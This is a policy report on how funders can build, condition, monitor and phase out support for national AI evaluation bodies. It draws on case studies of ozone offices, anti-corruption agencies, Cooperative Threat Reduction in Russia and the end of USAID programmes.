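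Developing countries are ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). But the agency, a campaign group, is worried that HCFC production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014. One country's exports are another's imports, so the two totals should roughly match over time, and a persistent gap may mean that some records are wrong.

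Reported figures have misled the treaty's members before. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that CFC-11 emissions had been rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to close CFC factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *High Stakes* describes how the discovery raised doubts about the treaty's controls. The fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional air monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting Executive Committee*. An ozone office that misreports its imports can't change the readings at a monitoring station in another country.

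The offices have not shown that they could survive without outside money. The slides of UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) advised considering whether funding for the offices would continue, especially in countries that use little of the controlled chemicals. TEAP's projections now run to 2035.

Small grants can also pay for too little. The fund has begun helping countries to cut HFCs, refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. TEAP examined one low-consuming country in each of seven funding bands, with grants of $145,000 to $360,000. Writing rules, setting up licences and similar basic work took 33 to 63 per cent of the money. One $180,000 plan set aside only $6,000 for training technicians. TEAP warns that programmes in the lower bands may be "compliant in design but constrained in implementation depth".

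An AI evaluation body could likewise spend a $100,000 grant on a strategy, a website and a launch event. The money would do more good if it paid one or two officials to keep a public list of the government's AI systems, which is closer to what an ozone office does.

### Anti-corruption agencies

Donors gave anti-corruption agencies much the same support that funders offer AI bodies, such as training, equipment and advisers. Norad's *Joint Evaluation of Support to Anti-Corruption Efforts 2002-2009* (2011), which six aid agencies commissioned from consultants, covers Bangladesh, Nicaragua, Tanzania, Viet Nam and Zambia. The agencies used the support to open regional offices, hire staff and write strategic plans. The evaluators judged the support relatively effective, although building capacity took longer and cost more than donors expected. They also found that the support had not reduced national-level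 corruption in any of the five countries.

Much of the reason lay outside the donors' control. The agencies needed public prosecutors' approval to bring a case, and they needed courts to convict. Their performance also depended on who led them. Bangladesh's commission pursued prominent suspects under one chairman and lost momentum after he was dismissed. Critics later called its earlier cases politically motivated.

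It was probably unrealistic to expect one agency to lower corruption across a country, and few projects had stated this as their aim. The evaluators also had little good evidence on corruption. But a survey in Bangladesh found that far fewer people reported offering or paying bribes to the police after a donor-supported reform programme. A funder can measure a change like that much more easily than a change in national corruption.

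Also in 2011, Norad published a broader study by Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues, which compared countries' progress on international corruption ratings. Countries with a dedicated anti-corruption agency had not improved more than countries without one. This is only weak evidence that the agencies are useless, because the ratings rely largely on opinions and change slowly. Governments may also set up agencies when corruption is getting worse, which would hide any benefit. But the study gives a funder no reason to assume that a new agency will work.

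National audit offices did better in the five countries, and the evaluators rated support for them highly effective. Donors paid for auditing software, training and new premises, so auditors no longer had to work in the offices of the people they audited. An audit office can also finish a report on its own, whereas an anti-corruption agency needs a court to finish a case.

A good audit may change nothing. In Sierra Leone, British support helped auditors clear much of a backlog, but the government took no corrective action on their reports, according to *Evaluation of DFID Country Programmes* (Poate, Balogun and colleagues, 2008). DFID was then Britain's aid ministry.

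### Sierra Leone's commission and its donors

Corruption was one of the causes of Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002, and Britain helped set up an Anti-Corruption Commission there. In July 2002 Britain's development minister, Clare Short, said her department, DFID, had allocated the Commission £1.45 million since October 2000, according to the UK Parliament's *Anti-Corruption Commission Sierra Leone*. DFID had helped design the Commission, refurbish its offices and buy equipment, and four British experts were working there.

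DFID's annual reviews pointed to problems from 2002 onwards. The commission concentrated on prosecuting prominent people, and the 2003 and 2004 reviews suggested that this might not work in Sierra Leone. DFID acknowledged in its plan for a second phase that the government's commitment was weak. The commission brought few cases, most of them minor. In mid-2005 the government removed the commissioner, and the attorney general seemed unwilling to prosecute prominent suspects.

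DFID's office in Sierra Leone decided to close the project, but London pressed it to reconsider. DFID continued limited support for a time, which damaged its reputation, and then stopped. In 2007 a DFID report found that the commission had pursued 15 of the 64 cases it examined the year before, including those of a headmaster and a hospital payroll officer, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Corruption threat to aid in Sierra Leone* (2007). The former commissioner, Val Collier, complained to the newspaper that donors spent much of their money on foreign consultants who wrote reports.

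Poate and colleagues call the support a failure but concede that Sierra Leone's president and vice-president originally proposed the focus on prominent suspects. DFID had the evidence it needed to stop or change the project but struggled to act on it, partly because of the British government's wider position on corruption.

Sierra Leone's Anti-Corruption Commission improved after the opposition won the 2007 election on a promise to fight corruption. A 2008 law gave it powers of arrest and prosecution, according to the commission's *Scars, Sacrifices, Sanctions*, and senior officials soon appeared in court. *Overview of corruption and anti-corruption in Sierra Leone*, a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4, says the reforms significantly improved the commission's ability to investigate and prosecute. The staff and offices that Britain had paid for may have helped, but they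 had achieved little while the government did not want results.

The commission still depended heavily on its leader. Abdul Tejan-Cole, who ran it during the 2008 reforms, left abruptly, and students interviewed by VOA disagreed about how much this would hurt its work. U4's *Overview of corruption and anti-corruption in Sierra Leone* (2023) reports a concern that the commission might target only people outside the ruling party.

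Britain returned in 2016 with Pay No Bribe, a scheme through which citizens could report bribes by phone or online. The commission sent the reports to six ministries and agencies for a response. When all six replied on time, DFID's *Annual Review 2016 Summary Sheet* (2017) concluded that "the system is already having an impact". But they could have replied on time without preventing any bribes.

### Why funders pay for appearances

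Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments fail to carry out reforms, call this problem isomorphic mimicry. An institution copies the outward form of one that works without being able to do the same job. They compare it to a harmless snake that scares off predators because it has the colours of a venomous one. The term also draws on work by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell on why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other.

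Funders reward the outward form of capacity because it is easy to see. A grant officer has to spend the year's budget and report results to people who will never visit the country. A new law, a new office or a rising count of people trained is easy to report, but better judgement among the staff may take years to develop and is difficult to describe in a report. Poate and colleagues found this pattern in DFID's projects in Sierra Leone, where targets mostly recorded things delivered and seldom described a change in anyone's behaviour.

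Recipients produce the appearance of capacity because it brings in money at little political risk. A minister can welcome an anti-corruption commission that has no means of convicting his friends. The staff get salaries and foreign training, and they may sincerely believe that real capacity will follow.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against giving a new institution more work than it can handle, which they call premature load bearing. DFID's project to strengthen Sierra Leone's parliament covered twelve committees, some of which did not exist when DFID designed the project. DFID eventually cancelled it for lack of support in parliament.

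An AI evaluation body could have a founding law, a director, a seat in the international network and forty trained staff, and still be unable to find a fault that the developer hadn't already disclosed. WHO makes a similar distinction for medicines regulators, checking their performance separately from their maturity level.

The ozone offices had an easier job than the anti-corruption agencies, and an AI body has something in common with each.

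| | Ozone office | Anti-corruption agency | AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder wants | Lower use of listed chemicals | Less corruption | Sound tests that people act on |
| How far the institution controls this | Largely, through import licences | Little, because it needs prosecutors and courts | It controls the tests but not what others do about them |
| What outsiders can check | Customs records and air measurements | Surveys and court cases | Logs, repeat tests and known-answer tests |
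| Who loses if it works well | Importers, though the fund compensates many firms | Often the people who appoint its head | Ministries and developers whose systems fail |

The last row suggests that an AI body will face more political resistance than an ozone office. A funder can write grant conditions that show fairly quickly whether the body carries out audits that embarrass ministers, though no conditions can make ministers welcome those audits.

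### What a fake would cost

A condition separates real capacity from its appearance if a capable body can meet it cheaply and an incapable one can't. If a funder pays $60,000 to any body that completes a $30,000 training programme, capable and incapable bodies both make $30,000, so completing it doesn't show the funder which bodies are capable.

Now suppose the funder pays the same $60,000 to a body that can test an unfamiliar hospital system within 30 days. A capable body does this for $20,000 and keeps $40,000. An incapable one would need to hire consultants for $150,000 and would lose $90,000, so it is better off not pretending. If the payment were $300,000, however, the incapable body could hire the consultants and still make $150,000, so attaching a very large sum to one condition encourages faking.

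A funder can ask what a body would have to do to cheat on a condition and roughly what that would cost, though it can't know the exact figure. If cheating costs less than honest work, the funder should rewrite the condition.

### Designing the tranches

The twelve-person body costed earlier needs $2.26 million a year. Salaries and security, with their overheads, take $1.66 million. Computing, with its overheads, takes the other $0.6 million. A funder could work out its tranches in this order:

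1. **Protect the basics.** It pays for salaries and security regardless of results, unless it finds misuse. Testers who might lose their pay over one missed deadline will look for other jobs.
2. **Decide how much to attach to conditions.** Half of the computing money, $0.3 million, is a reasonable start. If the body misses every condition it can run fewer tests, but nobody loses a job.
3. **Choose results the body controls and the funder can see.** A published test qualifies. A new law doesn't, because parliament votes on it, and neither does a developer's decision to fix a fault.
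4. **Pay for each condition separately.** If an honest body has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of five conditions, and the chances are independent, it will meet all five only 59 per cent of the time. An all-or-nothing tranche of $300,000 would then pay it $177,000 on average. Five payments of $60,000 would pay it $270,000.
5. **Agree on who checks.** The checker should work for neither the body nor the funder's grant officer, and both sides should approve the choice. If the funder pays against the checker's advice, or refuses to pay, it should publish its reasons.
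6. **Leave time for the check.** A body that sends its evidence in month eight can have a decision by month ten and the money before its accounts run dry in month twelve.

Missing one condition costs the body a fifth of the conditional money, so the separate payments work somewhat like the ozone fund's per-kilogram cuts. The funder should also check the conditions for loopholes, such as the one about replacement energy that let Bulgaria delay closing its reactors.

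A new body may be able to handle only two or three conditions in its first year. If so, the funder should make less of the money conditional rather than raise the payment for each condition, since larger payments make it worthwhile to fake compliance.

### Conditions to avoid

The conditions below sound sensible, and many grant agreements contain something like them.

| Condition | How the body or its government could game it |
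|---|---|
| Parliament passes a law founding the body by June | The law passes with no budget and no right to publish |
| The body trains 40 officials in AI testing | It sends whoever is free, and counts people twice if they attend two courses |
| It publishes 12 evaluations a year | It runs 12 superficial tests, or splits one test into several reports |
| It finds that 80 per cent of the systems it tests are safe | It picks easy systems or lowers the pass mark |
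| It finds at least ten serious faults | It tests systems it already knows are bad, or calls small faults serious |
| Two developers fix faults it has found | It agrees on trivial fixes with them in advance |

The body would be most tempted to game the requirement to publish 12 evaluations. If a thorough test takes 20 staff days and a superficial one takes 4, it could meet the requirement with 48 staff days of superficial testing instead of 240 days of thorough testing. A funder that judged the body by its number of reports could not tell which kind of testing it had done.

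The fourth and fifth conditions tie payment to a particular kind of finding, which would give readers reason to doubt the results. The last condition also depends on developers, who can refuse to fix a real fault. A funder should track corrected faults but not pay for them.

Some of these things are still worth having. A funder can press for a founding law before signing the agreement, or refuse to fund a body that isn't allowed to publish. The funder should not pay extra when the law passes.

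### Conditions worth trying

The following five conditions could each carry $60,000. A body could game these too, so each needs a safeguard.

| Condition | How the body could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| By January it publishes a list of the year's tests, and by December it publishes a result for each one or explains why there is none | It lists only easy tests | Hospitals, auditors and other users choose a third of the list |
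| The checker picks three finished tests at random and finds complete logs that support the published scores | It invents logs | The checker compares them with the cloud company's bills |
| It tests a system that the checker names, within 30 days and with its own staff | It hires consultants quietly | The checker interviews the testers and watches them rerun part of the test |
| It corrects any error that comes to light within 60 days and explains publicly what it has changed | It admits small errors and hides large ones | The checker includes known-answer tests among its ordinary jobs |
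| It answers complaints from the public within 60 days, and the checker finds that most of a random sample of replies deal with the substance | It sends stock replies, as ministries could have done under Pay No Bribe | The checker telephones some of the people who complained |

The second condition can reveal widespread faking with only a few checks. If the body faked 6 of its 12 tests, a random sample of three would include at least one fake 91 per cent of the time. If it faked only 3, the chance would fall to 62 per cent. A checker who suspects only a few fakes should take a larger sample, or pick the reports that took the fewest days.

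Under the fourth condition, the funder pays the body for dealing openly with errors. If it paid instead for passing the known-answer tests, staff would have a strong reason to find out which jobs were tests. But the funder should not ignore repeated failures, which may mean that the body needs training or that the funder chose badly.

Secret tests need a checker with security clearance. If no such person exists, the funder should leave them out of the payment conditions.

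The grant agreement can use plain language. Its first condition might read: "The funder will pay $60,000 within 30 days of the checker's written notice that the body has published, for every test on its January list, either a result or a full explanation of why there is none. The payment does not depend on what any test found." The checker should tell the funder only whether the body has met the condition, so that a grant officer who dislikes a finding has less opportunity to dispute the payment.

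### Allowing for honest failure

Good testers attempt some tests that don't produce usable results. A developer may withdraw a model halfway through, or two experts may disagree about the answers so often that the scores are meaningless. A funder that pays only for completed tests encourages the body to avoid difficult ones.

Suppose the first condition's $60,000 covers 12 tests, or $5,000 each. An easy test succeeds 95 per cent of the time and a hard one 50 per cent. If the funder pays only for results, the easy test earns the body $4,750 on average and the hard one $2,500. If the funder also pays in full for a well-documented failure, both earn $5,000, and the body can choose the test that matters more.

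Most obviously, a body could abuse this by reporting failures for tests it never attempted. Logs and computing bills make this harder, since a genuine failure usually leaves records of the attempts. The body should also explain what went wrong in enough detail for another team to avoid the same mistake. If more than half of the year's tests fail, the funder should ask why before it considers cutting funding. The cause may be poor access to models, which extra training won't fix.

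Paying for failure also gives the funder earlier warning. Staff who lose money whenever they report a problem will report fewer of them, and the funder may not hear of a withdrawn model or a departing expert until the body misses its targets at the end of the year.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a problem that local people want solved, trying small solutions and adjusting them quickly. For an AI body, the problem might be a benefits system that rejects too many valid claims. The first year's conditions could cover one audit of that system and the body's replies to people who complained about the system. The funder and the body can rewrite the conditions each year, because a body that faces the same ones every time can learn to meet them without doing the work.

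## How to monitor support, respond to misuse and leave

Annual checks of grant conditions can miss a lot, because an evaluation body can lose its best testers or its freedom to publish within a few months. Funders therefore need to monitor the body between payments. They should also decide in advance how they will respond to warning signs, and how the support will end if none appear.

### Which signs come early

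Political interference is probably the first sign of trouble. For example, a ministry may add an approval step, or an official may start sitting in when staff plan tests. These changes never appear in the accounts, so the funder will usually learn of them only by talking to staff. Spending and test output are easier to measure, but they mostly reveal trouble after the damage is done.

| Sign | Where a funder can see it | How soon | Innocent explanation |
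|---|---|---|---|
| Political interference | Changes in who approves tests and reports | Often first | A new government is reviewing every agency |
| Staff departures | A monthly staff list and talks with leavers | Within weeks | A company offered better pay |
| Odd computing use | The cloud company's monthly bill | Within a month | The body is waiting for model access |
| Publication delays | The gap between finishing a report and publishing it | After several reports | A developer disputes the facts |
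| Other odd spending | Quarterly accounts | Three to six months | A supplier delivered late |
| Falling test output | The body's yearly list of tests | Up to a year | The tests were harder than expected |

Some of these signs are hard to interpret when the numbers are small. Suppose 15 per cent of testers leave in an ordinary year. In a twelve-person body, two or more would then leave in the same quarter about 8 per cent of the time, so a funder would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing such a quarter in a year. Three or more would leave in about 1 per cent of quarters. Two departures are a reason to ask who left and why, and three are a reason to visit, though friends sometimes leave together for a new employer.

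A funder can learn more from delays in publishing reports than from departures. Suppose a body publishes twelve reports in a year and four of them embarrass the government. If content had no effect on timing, the chance that those four would also be the four slowest would be 1 in 495. A developer or ministry may have good reasons to dispute a critical report, so the funder should ask to see the correspondence before concluding that someone is deliberately holding back bad news.

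A fall in the computing bill can matter as much as an unexplained rise, because it may mean that testing has stopped.

Monitoring also takes up the testers' time. If three funders each want a quarterly report that takes five days to prepare, the reports will take 60 working days a year, over a quarter of one tester's time. The funders could instead share one monthly page with the staff list, the computing bill and the dates of finished reports.

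### What American inspectors could see in Russia

The United States has tried to check the use of its aid in a much more secretive setting. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid Russia and its neighbours to destroy or secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The agreements gave the Americans a right to audit and examine what they had paid for. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) describes how this worked.

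An American team had to give 30 days' notice and could visit each project at most three times a year. It usually counted equipment and checked records of how it was used. Russia refused to let Americans into its nuclear warhead stores, so the two sides agreed to use photographs instead. The team handed over cameras, film and a unique identifier that had to appear in every picture. Russian officials photographed the equipment and brought the pictures to the Americans, who compared them with their lists.

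The photographs were good evidence that a fire engine or a warhead container existed and that Russian officials had recently been next to it. They could not show what anyone did with it afterward. The Americans had to take that on trust or rely on intelligence reports, which a foundation does not have.

GAO concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably account for at least 95 per cent of the aid by value, but the share for equipment may have been much lower. Most of the $2.5 billion went on services, such as contractors who cut up submarines, and only $340 million on equipment. The unverified aid, worth up to $125 million, was mostly equipment, so more than a third of the equipment supplied may have been unaccounted for.

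The formal audits added little where the Americans already had access. In October 2000 a project manager visited a site in Ukraine and saw 16 of its 33 American dump trucks. An audit team visited the same site in December and saw 17. Nine of the 23 audits planned for that year never took place, mainly because of a dispute with Russia, and officials said they could account for the equipment without those audits. The teams did not examine whether the projects were working. GAO advised the Pentagon to send them where it knew least and to have them judge the projects' results as well as check equipment.

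The Pentagon's report to Congress for 1999 was also almost a year late, so members considered the next budget without it. A funder should set the due date of each monitoring report by working back from its next payment.

A funder of AI testing could adapt the photograph method to work that it cannot watch. On the morning of a check, the checker would send the body a code word. The body's staff would run an agreed harmless task on the secret system and return a log containing the code word. The log would show that the system worked and that staff controlled it that day but, like the photographs, it would not show how they used the system on other days.

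### The store at Mayak

The largest gap in American knowledge concerned a storage facility at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. The United States had paid most of the cost of the facility, which was designed to hold plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads. The Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help Russia design it. In 1996 the Russian atomic energy minister promised, in a joint statement with the American defence secretary, that the United States would be able to confirm how Russia used it.

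By February 1999 negotiators had drafted part of an agreement, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999). American monitors would visit six times a year and download data from the sensors that tracked each container. Each year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the tag on every container in them against the records, and scan one container from each shaft.

These terms were fairly strong. The 120 shafts were about 4 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 3,000. If Russia had secretly removed containers from 30 of them, the monitors would have had about a 71 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those in a year, and 91 per cent over two years.

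But the draft did not settle where the plutonium came from, and the Americans wanted evidence that Russia was taking warheads apart. Russia planned to reshape the plutonium before sending it to Mayak. The monitors could then confirm that it was pure enough for weapons, but not that it had ever been in one. Russia refused to let it be measured before it was reshaped, partly because the United States was not paying for anything at the plant that reshaped it. A funder that pays for one part of an evaluation body's work may likewise have no right to inspect the rest. For example, a funder that pays for computing may never see who receives the confidential results.

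Congress tried to use money as leverage by holding back the 1998 funds for Mayak until the two governments had an agreement that included "the principle of transparency". The condition applied only to that year's funds and required much less than a right to scan containers. Meanwhile, Russia did not pay its half of the cost. The American estimate rose from $275 million for half of a two-building store to $413 million for most of a single building.

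The Pentagon finished that building in December 2003 for about $335 million and handed it over to Russia, still without a detailed agreement. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) concluded that the United States had "no reasonable assurance" that Russia would store only material from dismantled weapons there and would not reuse it.

Russia began loading the store in July 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Accounts differ on whether the two sides had agreed on transparency and access by then. NTI's *Mayak Production Association*, a profile by an American nuclear security charity, says they had resolved their disagreements. But Podvig (2009), in *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex*, dates the loading to 2007 and reports that negotiations on transparency were still going on almost two years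 later. His account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and was written closer to the events.

The money may not have been wasted, because a strong building protects plutonium from thieves whether or not Americans can look inside, and theft was one of their main fears. A secret AI testing unit is much less useful to a foreign funder if nobody can inspect it. The Americans' mistake was mainly timing, since they had the most bargaining power before construction started and very little after they handed over the building. A funder should sign the terms of access before its first payment.

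### Rocket fuel that never arrived

Two other projects failed even though the Americans could see what their own contractors were doing. In 1993 Russia asked for help to destroy heptyl, a liquid fuel drained from dismantled missiles, and the Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant. In January 2002, when the plant was almost ready to test, Russian officials revealed that nearly all the fuel had gone to their commercial space programme, and nobody ever used the plant.

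According to GAO, the agreement did not require Russia to supply the fuel or let Americans inspect the tanks. Russian officials had earlier said that the space programme could not use the fuel, and the Americans believed them. A funder could make the same mistake if it bought computing for a body that tests hospital software before the hospitals had agreed in writing to hand the software over. The funder should check each year that the hospitals still have the software and still intend to share it.

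The second project was a plant to destroy solid rocket motors, which cost almost $100 million to design. Residents had protested from the start, but managers did not list the land permit as a risk until April 2002. The regional government refused the permit in January 2003. The contract covered all of the design and construction, so there was no natural stopping point.

From 2003 the Pentagon divided projects into three phases and set conditions for moving from one to the next. It also wrote down what each government had to do, and either side could halt work if the other failed to do it. In March 2004 Russia was insisting on unnecessary design changes to a boiler house at Shchuch'ye, where the Americans were building a plant to destroy chemical weapons. The Pentagon stopped new construction there until June, when Russia dropped the demand.

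Stopping work succeeded at Shchuch'ye, where Russia could give up a boiler house design while losing little. Holding back money had not worked at Mayak, where the terms would have exposed nuclear secrets. Withholding money probably works best when the other side loses little by complying.

### From a query to a public exit

A funder has five broad responses to a bad sign, and each has costs for people who did nothing wrong.

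| Response | Cost to the funder | Cost to the body's honest staff | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A few hours' work | A day or two of finding records | Little, unless the problem is urgent |
| Private warning | Some goodwill, and wrongdoers learn what it knows | Pressure from both the funder and their managers | People go on relying on doubtful results |
| Withheld tranche | A dispute, and money that does nothing meanwhile | Less computing, and worry about their jobs | Fewer tests |
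| Redirected support | A second set of checks and contracts | Work and perhaps colleagues move elsewhere | Tests continue, but the state body is weaker |
| Public exit | Its influence and access, and some embarrassment | Lost jobs, and suspicion that they informed | The tests end, but people know why |

Suppose a body finishes an audit of police software but has not published it four months later. When the funder asks why, the director says the interior ministry wants a legal review. The funder could then write privately to the director and the minister, giving them 30 days to publish the audit or identify the legal problem.

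If nothing happens, the funder could withhold the $60,000 that depends on publishing every listed result. But this is under 3 per cent of the twelve-person body's yearly budget. A minister who wants to suppress the audit will hardly notice, and the loss will fall on the testers who wrote it. When the government is at fault, the funder should first withhold something the government itself wants, such as a joint announcement or training places for its officials.

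Redirecting the support may be better still. The funder could keep supporting the body's hospital work and pay a university to test the same software, provided the police have to open it to outside researchers. The university's report would reach the public, so the ministry would gain nothing by continuing to block the first report. The funder would have to check the university too.

If a quarterly report is late, the funder should only send a query. If it learns that testers have passed hacking methods to an offensive unit, it should copy the logs and bills and suspend the computing and access it provides before asking questions, because a query would give people time to delete the evidence. It can keep paying salaries while it investigates, because most of the staff will have done nothing wrong.

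A public exit has the most serious drawbacks, but it can warn other donors, as it did when Denmark left the drug enforcement programme in Iran and others followed. The grant agreement should let the funder publish its reasons for leaving and require the body to stop using the funder's name. The funder's public statement should leave out any fact that only one or two of the body's staff knew, since officials will look for whoever told the funder.

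Before any crisis, the funder should also decide who has the power to stop the support, to avoid a dispute like the one between Britain's aid offices over Sierra Leone.

### An abrupt end

Funders also leave for reasons unrelated to the recipient. Promoting the Quality of Medicines Plus was an American aid programme to help poorer countries keep bad medicines off the market. The aid agency USAID funded it, and U.S. Pharmacopeia, a non-profit that sets standards for medicines, led it, as U.S. Pharmacopeia's *Global health experts launch new USAID program to strengthen medical product quality* explains. The programme ended when the American government dismantled USAID in 2025.

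On 20 January that year, hours after taking office, Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. USAID's partners received notices to stop work. Some could no longer deliver medicines they already had in stock, and others could not open their clinics, according to CPHI Online's *Trump administration halts global supply of HIV, malaria, tuberculosis drugs*, a trade press report. The government allowed some life-saving aid to resume within days, but had cancelled most of USAID's programmes by March.

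These documented effects concern patients and clinics. The effect on regulators is much harder to establish, and laboratories did not necessarily close wherever the programme had worked. Harm to regulators would also be slower to appear. Patients notice a locked clinic immediately, but a regulator that tests half as many tablets looks much the same from outside for months. An AI evaluation body that lost its computing power could similarly keep its offices, website and seat in the international network.

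The pause was worse than an ordinary budget cut because it came without notice and stopped partners from using supplies they already had. A grant agreement can deal with both problems by promising six months' notice, except in cases of misuse, and by letting the body finish work with whatever it has already received.

A new government may ignore its predecessor's promises, however, so some of the money should be out of its reach. At the start, a funder could pay three months of the model budget, $565,000, to an independent trustee, who would release it only if the support stopped suddenly. It would cover wages while staff looked for other money, finished reports and moved their records somewhere safe. If the support ended normally, the trustee would return the money or put it towards the last year's costs.

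### A five-year handover

A funder can avoid ending support abruptly by tapering it, so that the funder's share falls each year and the state's rises. On the yearly budget of $2.26 million, a five-year taper works out as follows.

| Year | Funder's share | Funder pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $2.260m | $0 |
| 2 | 75% | $1.695m | $0.565m |
| 3 | 50% | $1.130m | $1.130m |
| 4 | 25% | $0.565m | $1.695m |
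| 5 | 0% | $0 | $2.260m |
| Total | | $5.650m | $5.650m |

The taper costs the funder about $5.6 million, $1.13 million less than three years of full funding. It also raises the treasury's bill by $565,000 a year, instead of by $2.26 million all at once in the fourth year.

The state pays most of any cost increase. If the budget grows by 5 per cent a year, the funder's total rises by about $0.3 million and the state's by $0.9 million, to roughly $6.5 million. The state must also keep paying after the fifth year. The funder should therefore negotiate the schedule with the finance ministry as well as the science or digital ministry that wants the body.

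The state should take over salaries first. In the fourth year, the funder's $565,000 would then pay for nearly all the computing, and the state would pay for nearly everything else. Testers would depend on the state for their wages and on the funder only for computing, which they could partly do without. But a ministry that pays the wages can threaten to cut them, so the funder should ask for a budget that parliament sets for several years at a time.

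The treasury may not keep its side of the agreement. If it paid only half of its share, the gap in the third year would be $565,000, and the body could keep all its staff by giving up nearly all of its computing. In the fourth year the gap would be about $850,000, and the body would also have to lose two testers, rising to five by the fifth year. The third year is therefore the time to decide what to do. The funder could hold its share at 50 per cent for one more year, which would add $1.13 million to its total, but a treasury that gets one extension may expect another. If the treasury has paid nothing by the third year, the funder would do better to help the staff move their work to a university or a regional centre while there are still twelve of them.

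The threat reduction programme also wound down its spending gradually. American funding for one scheme to protect Russian warhead stores fell from $74.1 million in 2007 to $9.6 million in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon finished installing the fences and alarms by the end of 2008 and set up a centre to train Russians to maintain them. Russia's defence ministry took over the work in 2013.

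It is less clear whether Russia has maintained the equipment. In 2007 GAO warned that the United States might be unable to check this at 44 warhead sites, because the two governments had not agreed on follow-up visits. The main agreement behind the programme lapsed in June 2013. By then Russia could afford the work itself, and its officials complained that Americans could inspect Russian sites while Russians had no similar access in the United States. In late 2014 Russia refused further American help with securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

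An evaluation body's government may come to resent one-sided inspection too. A funding government with its own AI institute could invite the body's staff to examine that institute's tests each year on the same terms. A foundation could open its grant files to them. Either funder could also include in the original agreement a visit one year after the last payment, and set aside the money for it at the start. The visitor would ask the staff to rerun an old test and check which reports the body had published since the funder left.
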